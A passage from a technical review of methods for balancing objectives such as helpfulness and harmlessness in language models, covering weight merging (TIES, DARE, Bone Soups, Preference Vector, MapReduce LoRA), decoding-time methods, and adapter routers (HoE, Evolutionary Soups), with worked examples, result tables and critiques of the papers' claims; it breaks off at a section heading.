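TIES deals with such conflicts in three steps. It first sets the smallest changes in each model to zero, on the assumption that they matter little. For each weight, it then finds whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction. In this example it would keep the rise of 0.6 and discard the harmlessness change.

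DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remainder by ten. Fewer weights then have changes from both models, so fewer changes conflict. DARE successfully merged the helpful and harmless versions of Mistral-7b in the earlier mixing experiments.

TIES and DARE resolve conflicts without measuring how the conflicting changes affect the rewards. TIES favours whichever objective produced the larger change, and DARE chooses at random. Both also edit individual weights, so a developer has to compute the product BA before applying them to an adapter's full effect. The edited matrix generally no longer has a low rank.

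### Bone Soups: training on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, use a small example to show that merging can give a poor result without any such failure. Their "model" has only two weights, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1), and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). Merging them equally gives (2, 0), with an average reward of −3.5. But the best model for equal preference weights is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. The merged model falls short because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, while a plain average gives both models' y values the same weight.

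Linear mode connectivity doesn't guarantee a good balance, because it holds in this example and the balance is still poor. Tuning the merging weights helps only partly, because the best point on the straight line between the two models scores −2.86.

Xie and colleagues therefore train each model on a mixture of the rewards. One maximises βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂ and the other (1 − β)r₁ + βr₂, with β between 0.5 and 1. For β = 0.6, the best models in the example are (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average is (2, −0.58), which scores within 0.001 of the optimum.

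The merging weights then need a correction, because each model already contains some of the other objective. If μ is the user's preference weight on the first objective and λ is the merging weight on the first model, matching the overall mixture requires

μ = βλ + (1 − β)(1 − λ), which gives λ = (μ − 1 + β) / (2β − 1).

With β = 0.6, setting μ to 0.6 selects the first model alone. Setting μ to 1 gives the first model a weight of 3 and the second a weight of −2, which extrapolates beyond both trained models. In the example, the resulting model scores −0.87 on r₁, while a model trained only on r₁ scores 0. Training on mixed rewards can therefore improve results at balanced settings but worsen them at extreme ones, though a larger β requires less extrapolation.

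Xie and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared it with rewarded soups and with multi-objective decoding, which combines the models' predictions instead of their weights. These are the hypervolumes (higher is better):

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
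| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Two rewards for summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

A prompt-based method called Rewards-in-Context did better on the summaries, at 1.23, but much worse on the other two pairs.

Some of the lead over rewarded soups may come from an extra step. After merging, Xie and colleagues move the model 10% to 50% further from its starting point, tuning the amount on validation data. The same step might have improved the rewarded soups too.

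A separate question-answering task provides better evidence that the correction to the merging weights matters. When Xie and colleagues merged the same models using the preference weights directly, performance was worse than with the full method on all three pairs of objectives, and worse than with rewarded soups on one.

Bone Soups needs no more training runs than rewarded soups, but it trains every model on all the rewards, so adding an objective means retraining every model.

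### Preference Vector: subtracting the opposite

Preference Vector keeps the objectives separate, so a developer can add a new one without retraining the others. It builds on task arithmetic, which treats the difference between a fine-tuned model and its starting point as a vector. Adding the vector to a model gives it the trained behaviour, and subtracting it reduces that behaviour.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train two models for each objective with DPO. One learns from the normal preference data, and the other from the same data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. For helpfulness, this produces a helpful model H⁺ and an unhelpful model H⁻. For harmlessness, it produces S⁺ and S⁻. The final model is

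θ = θ₀ + a(H⁺ − H⁻) + b(S⁺ − S⁻),

where θ₀ is the shared starting model. The developer can change a and b at any time. They don't have to sum to 1, so raising one doesn't require lowering the other, and a negative value reverses the behaviour.

Subtracting the reversed model probably removes changes unrelated to the preference. Both models are trained on the same prompts and responses, so both may adapt to features such as the dataset's style. Subtraction cancels these shared changes and leaves the ones that depend on which response was chosen.

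Liang and colleagues trained two Llama models and Mistral-7b on PKU-SafeRLHF. They scored helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models, and had GPT-4o rate how far the replies to 817 ordinary factual questions were refusals, from 0 to 1. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama were as follows:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 0.19 |
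| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 0.21 |
| Single DPO model, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| Preference Vector, DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 0.10 |
| Preference Vector, PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 0.70 |

Preference Vector trained with DPO was more helpful but less harmless than rewarded soups on all three base models. It also took four hours to train, compared with 31 for rewarded soups. But the two methods differed in training algorithm as well as in how they merged models. When Liang and colleagues trained Preference Vector with PPO instead, it beat rewarded soups on both reward scores even though it refused most of the ordinary questions.

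Human judgments showed a similar trade-off. Volunteers ranked the replies of four systems to at most 50 prompts for each objective. Preference Vector with DPO had a win rate of 78% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, compared with 38% and 59% for rewarded soups.

To test whether the reversed models are necessary, Liang and colleagues also combined only the changes from the normal models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this lowered helpfulness from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. However, subtracting the reversed model also lengthens the vector. Based on the angles they report, the full vector would be about 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as the normal one if both models moved equally far from the start. Some of the gain may therefore come from a larger change, and a fairer test would have scaled the normal vector up to the same length.

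#### Adding emotional support and honesty

Liang and colleagues then added two objectives to the 3-billion-parameter Llama without retraining the helpfulness or harmlessness vectors. The new objectives were emotionally supportive counselling and honesty, which here means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing uncertainty.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
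|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, the model scored higher on every objective than with none. But the counselling vector on its own reduced honesty below its starting level, which resembles the loss of accuracy from warmth training. Adding the honesty vector more than reversed this drop, but slightly lowered the counselling score. Helpfulness and harmlessness both scored lower with all four vectors than with only their own two, so separate training did not prevent the objectives from interfering with each other.

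The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may have been mild. Their vectors pointed partly in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Results might be worse on data where the two objectives conflict more.

Liang and colleagues probably trained all the weights rather than adapters. Their training settings include no adapter rank, and their DPO learning rate of 10⁻⁶ is typical of full fine-tuning. The same subtraction would work with adapters, although combining four adapters of rank r could produce a change of rank up to 4r. Their experiments don't show whether low-rank training would separate the preferences equally well.

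### MapReduce LoRA: merging repeatedly

Chen and colleagues designed MapReduce LoRA for adapters. They train one adapter per objective in parallel, average the adapters, and add the result to the base model. They then reset the adapters and train them again from the merged model.

Repeating the training and merging can improve the result because each adapter starts the next round from the latest merge, but the rounds must be short. In Xie and colleagues' two-weight example, training each model to its optimum would produce the same merge, (2, 0), in every round. With short rounds, the model trained on the more sensitive reward moves further, and the average gradually shifts towards a better balance.

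Chen and colleagues claim to prove that this process reaches the best model for the average of the rewards. The proof assumes that the process can stop only at such a model, which is not generally true. In the same example, repeated merging with a step size of 0.1, which the proof allows, settles at about (2, −0.45) instead of (2, −0.6). The average reward there is −2.65, still much better than the −3.5 from a single merge.

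In the language experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PPO and merged three times. They report gains of 43.4% in helpfulness and 136.7% in harmlessness. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. A rise from 0.5 to 1 is a gain of 100%, but adding one point to every score would make it a gain of 33%.

The plotted fronts are more informative. The front for helpfulness and harmlessness moved outwards with each merge and ended up beyond those of rewarded soups and Bone Soups. Chen and colleagues used the same data and training settings as Xie and colleagues, but copied the curves for the rival methods from Xie and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods. Some of the gain could also come from additional training. Chen and colleagues checked this only for image generation, where more frequent merging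 still helped when the total number of training steps was held fixed.

Repeated merging also limits how far the user can steer the model, because the user can choose new merging weights only for the last round of adapters. The earlier rounds are already merged into the base model, with equal weights by default.

### Combining predictions instead of weights

Multi-objective decoding keeps the models separate and, for each token, takes a weighted average of their logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Sure". The harmless model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the helpful model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

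This approach never averages the weights, so it doesn't depend on linear mode connectivity and works even if the models' weights are far apart, provided the models use the same vocabulary. But every model must run for every token, so with two objectives it takes about twice as much computation as running a merged model. Using adapters reduces the memory needed but not the computation.

Rame and colleagues found that combining predictions scored better than merging weights in an image-captioning experiment. In Xie and colleagues' language experiments, however, the hypervolumes of multi-objective decoding and rewarded soups were within 0.03 of each other on all three pairs of objectives. Decoding's clearest advantage was on their controllability measure, where it scored 1.00 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.84 for rewarded soups. Bone Soups also scored 1.00, had a higher hypervolume,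 and required running only one model.

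## HoE: routing between frozen adapters

HoE (Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts) lets the user set preference weights, as merging does, and uses small routers to adjust the mixture of adapters word by word, much like PMoL. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds it mostly from existing models and calls it "training-free". HoE beat rewarded soups in most of the paper's tests, but did worst on the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

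### Compressing whole models into adapters

HoE starts from a pretrained model and one copy of it fine-tuned for each objective. As in task arithmetic, it subtracts the pretrained weights from each copy's weights to get the change τ from fine-tuning. It then compresses each change into a LoRA adapter.

The compression relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices, from largest to smallest:

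τ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Keeping only the first r terms gives a matrix of rank r, and no other matrix of that rank approximates the change with a smaller squared error. The vectors sₖuₖ become the columns of B, and the vectors vₖᵀ become the rows of A. If the sizes sₖ are 3, 1 and 0.5, the first term keeps 88% of the squared size of the change.

The closest matrix doesn't necessarily give the closest output, because some inputs are much more common than others. Li and colleagues found that plain decomposition noticeably reduced accuracy, so they used a version that accounts for the layer's typical inputs.

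They describe the remaining loss as negligible, which is true for some skills but not for mathematics. Compressing a mathematics model to rank 128 lowered its GSM8K score from 70.6% to 66.3%. A Chinese-language model's score fell only from 38.6% to 37.8% at the same rank, and a coding model's from 17.1% to 16.7% at rank 256.

HoE also needs adapters for intermediate balances. Li and colleagues use DARE and PCB-merging to merge the uncompressed changes, then compress the result. PCB-merging strengthens changes that suit several objectives and weakens those that conflict. Their main system for three objectives has four adapters: one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and a merged one for equal weights.

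Li and colleagues say that merging improves performance by 40% over simply adding the changes together, but only coding, one of the three skills they tested, improved that much, from 9.8% to 13.7%. Mathematics rose from 48.7% to 50.4%, and Chinese from 35.4% to 35.7%. PCB-merging without compression reached 54.3% on mathematics and 16.5% on coding, so compression probably removed much of the gain.

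### From the user's weights to the layer's output

Each adapter and router in HoE specialises in one balance of objectives, given by its preference weights. When a user sets new weights, HoE picks the experts whose weights are closest, as many as there are objectives, and expresses the user's weights as a mixture of theirs.

In Li and colleagues' example, the user gives helpfulness a weight of 5/9, harmlessness 3/9 and humour 1/9. HoE selects the helpfulness adapter at (1, 0, 0), the merged adapter at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and a router trained for (1/2, 1/2, 0). The mixture is

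2/9 × (1, 0, 0) + 1/3 × (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + 4/9 × (1/2, 1/2, 0) = (5/9, 3/9, 1/9).

The two adapters can use their shares of 2/9 and 1/3 directly. The router has no adapter of its own, so it divides its 4/9 among existing adapters, limited to the three closest to its own weights, here the merged, helpfulness and harmlessness ones. In a 2025 version of the paper, Li and colleagues give the router's scores at each layer as Wᵀx + b, where x is the layer's input.

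The example ends with final weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on two adapters and zero on the others, but leaves out the router's scores. The numbers work if the router splits its share between the helpfulness and merged adapters in the same proportions:

- helpfulness adapter: 2/9 + 4/9 × 0.4 = 0.4
- merged adapter: 1/3 + 4/9 × 0.6 = 0.6

The layer's output is then

h = W₀x + 0.4 B₁A₁x + 0.6 B₄A₄x,

where B₁A₁ is the helpfulness adapter and B₄A₄ the merged one. At the next word the router might give its whole share to the harmlessness adapter, which would make the weights 2/9 for helpfulness, 4/9 for harmlessness and 1/3 for the merged adapter. So the user's preferences fix 5/9 of the mixture here, and the router controls the rest.

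The example doesn't quite follow the rule of picking the nearest experts. It uses the helpfulness adapter, which is 0.57 away from the user's weights, although the same diagram includes a router for (1/2, 0, 1/2) that is 0.52 away. Using that router instead would require a weight of −1/3 on the merged adapter, and HoE's weights can't be negative. A working system has to choose experts that surround the user's weights, even if others are nearer.

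### Training the routers

Li and colleagues freeze the adapters and train each router separately for its own preference weights λ. They use Tchebycheff scalarization, which looks for the router that maximises

minᵢ λᵢ(Rᵢ − zᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the average reward on objective i and zᵢ is its target. With rewards below their targets, the minimum belongs to the objective with the largest weighted shortfall.

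Training directly on this formula is unstable, because each step improves only the worst objective. Once helpfulness catches up, harmlessness may become the worst, and training switches abruptly from one to the other. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Mirror Descent for Tchebycheff Scalarization in Multi-Objective Learning*, avoid the switching by training on all the objectives with weights that change gradually. The method is called online mirror descent. In HoE, each step multiplies an objective's weight wᵢ by

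exp( αλᵢ(zᵢ − Rᵢ) ),

where α is a step size, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Suppose two objectives matter equally, with λ = (0.5, 0.5) and α = 1, and helpfulness is 2 points short of its target while harmlessness is 1 point short. Starting from 0.5 each, the weights become 0.62 and 0.38 after one step. If the shortfalls didn't change, they would reach 0.88 and 0.12 after four. In practice the extra weight should raise helpfulness, and the weights stop shifting once the weighted shortfalls are equal.

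HoE runs this inside PPO. The value model has a separate output for each objective, so each response has one advantage per objective. The router learns from the sum of these advantages, each weighted by its wᵢ.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than Li and colleagues claim. They cite a convergence rate of log N / T for N objectives and T rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove only √(log N / T), so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the error instead of quartering it. The proof also requires each objective to be convex in the trained weights, which is not generally true of a neural network, and applies to an average of the models from all rounds.

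#### Why linear scalarization drifted

Li and colleagues also compared the two scalarizations in reinforcement learning. With linear scalarization, the model often drifted towards one end of the front, and training became unstable or collapsed. Training with Tchebycheff scalarization stayed stable and covered the whole front.

A dent in the front would explain the drift, since a weighted sum never selects a point inside a dent. A nearly straight front can also cause it. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness always add up to 1. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best weighted sum is at (1, 0), and a tiny change in the weights moves it to (0, 1). Tchebycheff scalarization with a target of (1, 1) picks (0.51, 0.49), and a small change in the weights barely moves that point. A nearly straight front may be the better explanation here, because Li and colleagues describe HoE's fronts as smooth and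 convex, without dents.

### Two objectives: rewarded soups and RiC

Li and colleagues first tested HoE on seven pairs of objectives with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. HoE's front dominated those of rewarded soups and multi-objective decoding at every weighting. All three methods used the same single-objective models, so the advantage must come from how HoE combines them. HoE also performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each balance of objectives.

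*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) was harder to beat. It trains one model to read the desired scores from its prompt. RiC scores each response in a dataset with several reward models, adds the scores to the response's prompt, and fine-tunes a rank-64 LoRA adapter to reproduce the response. After training, a user can write a prompt requesting scores that few responses in the data achieve.

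RiC sets a target score for each objective from its preference weight. Objectives with at least an equal share of the weight get the maximum score as their target, and the others get proportionally lower targets. With weights of (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the targets are the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores and a humour score a third of the way up the range. Such combinations are rare in the data, so RiC has an online stage in which the model writes new responses to high targets and is trained on the best of them.

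In Yang and colleagues' own tests, RiC beat rewarded soups and took 153 GPU hours to train, compared with 623 for rewarded soups and 1,477 for five separate PPO runs. Li and colleagues report that HoE did better than RiC on five of the seven pairs, but that RiC was slightly ahead on helpfulness and harmlessness at some weightings. They suggest that RiC's online stage helps when objectives conflict strongly.

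### Three objectives: first in 11 of 14

Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Li and colleagues then tested helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on two sets of prompts, P-Soups and HelpSteer2, that none of the models had seen in training. HoE ranked first in 11 of 14 comparisons. It won all six that involved only one objective and five of the eight that involved more than one. But the single-objective comparisons test how good the specialised adapters are, not how well HoE balances them.

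These are the results of the eight mixed comparisons. The last column is a larger version of HoE from a separate experiment.

| Prompts and objectives | Base model | Rewarded soups | RiC | PAD | HoE, one router | HoE, three routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, helpful and harmless | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| P-Soups, harmless and humorous | −0.07 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 1.79 | 1.86 |
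| P-Soups, humorous and helpful | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 1.91 |
| P-Soups, all three | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| HelpSteer2, helpful and harmless | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2, harmless and humorous | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| HelpSteer2, humorous and helpful | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
| HelpSteer2, all three | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.12 |

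HoE won mixed comparisons only when they included humour, where the base model was weakest and had the most room to improve. It lost both comparisons that mixed only helpfulness and harmlessness. On HelpSteer2 it scored 0.66, above the base model but below every other method. Its separate adapters are strong on that dataset, at 2.36 for helpfulness and 1.50 for harmlessness, so the loss comes from combining them.

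HoE lost three comparisons, all to PAD (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *PAD* leaves the language model frozen and trains a separate reward model that takes a description of the user's preferences as input. For each new token, the reward model scores the language model's ten most likely candidates. PAD then adds these scores to the candidates' log-probabilities and picks the candidate with the highest total. This makes generation two to three times slower and uses about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

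Li and colleagues found no published code for PAD, so they wrote their own version, which doesn't seem to have put PAD at a disadvantage. With all three objectives, their version averaged 1.06 on P-Soups and 0.96 on HelpSteer2, while Chen and colleagues report 0.85 and 0.70. Both teams give the same averages for the base model, 0.32 and 0.17. But rewarded soups did worse in Li and colleagues' tests (0.40 and 0.12) than in Chen and colleagues' (0.63 and 0.43). HoE would lead rewarded soups on either set of figures, but by less on Chen and colleagues'. The papers on two later systems, Evolutionary Soups and LambdaMix, report their own tests of HoE.

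### Five objectives: a higher average but less control

HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, rates responses on five qualities. Li and colleagues tested equal weights of 0.2 and then raised the weights on complexity and verbosity in two steps to 0.33 each, leaving 0.11 for each of the other three.

| Method and weighting | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
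| Rewarded soups, equal weights | 67.2 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 37.3 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| RiC, equal weights | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 41.1 | 43.8 | 61.1 |
| HoE, equal weights | 70.4 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 62.1 |
| Rewarded soups, complexity and verbosity favoured | 66.4 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 58.9 |
| RiC, complexity and verbosity favoured | 67.7 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 44.0 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| HoE, complexity and verbosity favoured | 69.8 | 70.8 | 77.4 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 62.1 |

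HoE has the highest average at both settings, but this average weights every objective equally, even when the user's preferences are unequal. In the last setting, weighting the scores by the user's preferences reduces HoE's lead over RiC from 2.5 points to 1.1.

RiC also responded more to the change in weights. Its verbosity score rose by 6.1 points and its complexity score by 2.9, compared with 1.8 and 0.4 for HoE, and it beat HoE on both of the qualities the user cared about most. But its correctness score fell by 8.3 points. HoE was safer for a user who wants good scores on everything, but gave less control.

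### How much the routers add

The routers distinguish HoE from a set of merged adapters, but most of its performance comes from the adapters. With four adapters and no router, HoE scored 1.06 on P-Soups and 1.04 on HelpSteer2 when all three objectives counted. Using one router lowered these scores to 1.03 and 1.01, while using three raised them to 1.15 and 1.12. A single router did help on pairs of objectives that included humour. For example, the score for harmlessness and humour on P-Soups rose from 1.70 to 1.79. Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

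The merged adapter made a larger difference on HelpSteer2, where HoE scored 0.79 with one router and only the three single-objective adapters, compared with 1.04 for four adapters alone.

With two objectives, adding one merged adapter improved the Pareto front mainly near the balance of objectives that adapter was built for. Adding a router as well covered nearly the whole front. Using a second merged adapter instead of the router also worked well, but it takes far more memory.

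Higher ranks gave better results. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues found that performance on mathematics was noticeably worse at ranks below 128, while rank 128 was enough for the assistant tasks. They now recommend rank 256. PMoL, by contrast, gained little from ranks above 8. This may be because PMoL trains its adapters at a low rank from the start, whereas HoE compresses a change that full fine-tuning could spread over many directions.

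### What "training-free" leaves out

Li and colleagues use "training-free" to mean that a developer doesn't have to retrain a whole model for each new objective. They word this more carefully in the abstract on the conference's website, where they claim only to avoid "model retraining". Someone still has to train the single-objective models, and those models must share a starting point for the subtraction to make sense. Public models exist for common objectives, but a developer who wants a particular kind of empathy would probably have to train one.

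Li and colleagues estimate the cost of training everything from scratch for three objectives, in hours on four A100 GPUs. The totals below multiply their hours per run by the number of runs:

| Method | Total training hours | Time to generate a response, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO-style models for five balances | 85 | 1.0 |
| RiC | 91 | 1.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 126 | 1.0 |
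| HoE | 132 | 1.23 |
| Separate PPO models for five balances | 210 | 1.0 |

HoE's routers account for only about six of its 132 hours, so HoE needs much less training than RiC if suitable models already exist. If they don't, it needs more training than RiC and the five DPO-style models, although Li and colleagues describe its training cost as significantly lower than that of the DPO-style models. The routers also require PPO with a reward model for every objective, so the developer still has to set up reinforcement learning.

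The storage figure may be too low as well. Li and colleagues list HoE at 7.64 billion parameters, 0.64 billion more than the base model. The difference matches four adapters of rank 64 on all of Llama 2's linear layers. At the recommended rank of 256, the four adapters would add about 2.6 billion parameters, more than a third of the base model's size.

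## Evolutionary Soups: choosing adapter weights per prompt and per layer

A router is useful only if different prompts need different mixtures of adapters. HoE gained little from routing, so it was unclear how often this happens. In Evolutionary Soups, released in August 2026, Kong and colleagues first measured how much choosing a mixture for each prompt could improve results, then trained their routers by evolutionary search instead of gradient descent. Their system had the best average scores of the steerable methods they tested, although some of the other methods seem to have performed worse than in their original papers.

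### How much the best mixture depends on the prompt

Two test prompts show that the best mixture of adapters can differ between prompts even when the user's preferences stay the same. When asked about drug testing, one version of the model explained how the tests work and scored 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.69 for safety, while another refused and scored 0.27 and 0.81. With equal preference weights, the explanation scores higher overall, 0.68 to 0.54. When asked for the best time to break into a house, one version answered and scored 0.82 for helpfulness and 0.13 for safety, while another refused and scored 0.31 and 0.79. With the same weights, the refusal scores higher, 0.55 to 0.48.

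To measure the possible gain, Kong and colleagues tried many mixtures on every prompt and kept whichever reply had the highest weighted score. They call this an oracle test, because in real use the mixture must be chosen before the scores are known. They compared the result with rewarded soups' simplest rule, which uses the preference weights directly as merging weights.

The gap between the simple rule and the oracle was largest on summaries, with weights of 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on faithfulness. The simple rule scored 0.600 and the oracle 0.749. The oracle's score is 24.7% higher, which Kong and colleagues describe as a loss of 24.7% of attainable utility, but the loss is 19.8% of the attainable 0.749. On their other two tasks, the oracle's largest gains over the simple rule were 19.3% for a general assistant and 13.1% for helpfulness and safety.

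These figures overstate what a router could gain. Any method that compares many replies and keeps the best will beat one that writes a single reply, even if the best mixture doesn't depend on the prompt. The oracle gained 19% on summaries even when one objective had all the weight, leaving nothing to balance. The simple rule may also be a poor choice for every prompt, in which case a better fixed mixture would close part of the gap. Kong and colleagues don't report the best fixed mixture's score, so we can't tell how much of the gap depends on the prompt.

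### A router that works at every layer

Evolutionary Soups has one LoRA adapter per objective, trained with PPO and then frozen. The adapters have rank 64 and change only the feed-forward part of each layer. If h is the output of the layer's attention part, the layer computes

output = FFN(h) + λ₁Δ₁(h) + … + λₙΔₙ(h),

where FFN is the frozen feed-forward network, Δᵢ is the change made by adapter i, and the weights λᵢ come from the router. The router is a network with about a million parameters that reads h. All 32 layers share the same router, but h differs from layer to layer and from token to token, so the weights differ too. A reply could lean on the safety adapter in the upper layers and on the helpfulness adapter lower down.

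The router turns its scores into weights with entmax. Kong and colleagues set entmax's one parameter to 1.2, which gives

λᵢ = max(0, 0.2zᵢ − t)⁵,

where zᵢ is the score of adapter i and t is whatever number makes the weights sum to 1. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.93 and 0.07, compared with 0.88 and 0.12 for softmax. With two adapters, the lower weight reaches exactly zero once the scores are 5 apart. Softmax would give that adapter a weight of 0.007, so at this setting the ability to switch an adapter off probably matters little.

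### One generation of the search

The search starts from 20 random routers for two objectives, or 40 for three. In each generation, it draws a new batch of 1,024 prompts, and the model replies to the whole batch with each router and each of the routers' offspring. Changing the prompts prevents a router from surviving for long just because it suits one batch. Reward models score the replies, and the search then discards every router that another one dominates.

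If too many remain, it keeps them one at a time, always adding the router that increases the hypervolume most. Suppose four routers remain, with the reference point at −0.1 on both objectives:

| Router | Helpfulness | Safety | Area on its own | Area added after router 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | – |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

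The search adds router 3 first because it covers the largest area. Router 4 covers almost as much, but router 3 already covers nearly all of that area. The search has room for three routers, so it keeps 3, 1 and 2.

The survivors become parents. Crossover builds a child by taking each of its parameters at random from one of two parents, and mutation adds random noise to some of them. The adapters and the base model never change. The search ran for 30 generations on helpfulness and safety, 80 on summaries and 105 on the assistant task.

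Kong and colleagues claim to prove that this selection never loses hypervolume on the prompts being scored, but the table gives a counterexample. If there is room for only two routers, the search keeps router 3 and one of the first two, a pair that covers 0.87, while routers 1 and 2 together cover 0.96. If routers 1 and 2 were the parents and router 3 their child, the new generation would be worse than the old one. Kong and colleagues wrongly assume that adding the best router at each step can't produce a worse set than the parents. Such losses may be rare when there is room for 20 or 40 routers, but the theory doesn't rule them out.

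### How the user sets the balance

The user's preference weights are used only to choose among finished routers. They don't affect the search, and the routers don't take them as input. The system stores each surviving router's average scores, uses them to calculate which router has the highest utility for the requested weights, and loads it. This takes almost no time, but the user gets at most 20 or 40 settings instead of a continuous range, and a small change in the weights may select the same router.

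The selected router adjusts the adapter weights to each prompt. A user who weights helpfulness and safety equally gets a router that does well on both on average, but it may still give one adapter much more weight on a particular question.

### Results on three tasks

Kong and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three tasks. Beaver involves balancing helpfulness and safety on questions from BeaverTails. Assistant covers harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on HH-RLHF, and Summary covers quality, faithfulness and semantic similarity. The scores below are averages over 11 preference settings for Beaver and 21 for each of the others, with every reward rescaled from 0 to 1.

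| Method | Beaver, weighted sum | Summary, weighted sum | Assistant, weighted sum | Beaver, shortfall | Summary, shortfall | Assistant, shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| RiC | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| HoE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
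| Evolutionary Soups | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| One model per balance | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The Tchebycheff measure is the shortfall, so lower is better. Evolutionary Soups improved on the best competing steerable method by 12% to 28% on this measure and by 3% to 9% on the weighted sum.

The gain came mostly from balanced settings. With equal weights, Evolutionary Soups scored 0.61 on Beaver, compared with 0.52 for rewarded soups and 0.46 for decoding. With all the weight on safety, these three methods and HoE all scored 0.96, because each could simply use the safety adapter.

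Part of the lead may come from how each method's settings were selected. Evolutionary Soups used the best of its routers for each preference, whereas the rival methods used the model their usual rule produced. Selecting the best rewarded soups mixture for each preference in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

RiC's result on Beaver looks like a failed run. Its safety score, calculated from the two utilities, never exceeds about 0.11 at any setting that gives safety some weight. Even with all the weight on safety, its replies were helpful but unsafe. RiC did much better in earlier tests, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it can work.

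#### The models trained for one balance

The last row of the table comes from training a separate model with PPO for each preference setting. Kong and colleagues describe this as full model training and treat it as an upper bound, but they don't say how many parameters were trained, and they list the same PPO settings as for the LoRA adapters. In Li and colleagues' version of this baseline, each run trained 0.8 billion parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model. The row therefore can't be used as a result for full fine-tuning.

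The separately trained models aren't a reliable upper bound either. With all the weight on safety, the separately trained model was trained on the same objective as the safety adapter but scored 0.65, compared with the adapter's 0.96, so something probably went wrong in that run. On Assistant, the separate models did have a higher weighted sum than Evolutionary Soups. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the frozen adapters, since a router can only recombine what the adapters have already learned.

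#### What the search costs

Training the adapters for all three tasks took 152 GPU hours, and rewarded soups needs no further computation. HoE also trains routers, which added 140 hours, while the search in Evolutionary Soups added 350. Training a separate model for every balance took 944 hours. Evolutionary Soups uses about half as many GPU hours as separate models, but more than three times as many as rewarded soups. Most of the search time is spent generating and scoring replies. Covering more objectives would require a larger population, and so more replies to generate and score.

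### Which parts of the method matter

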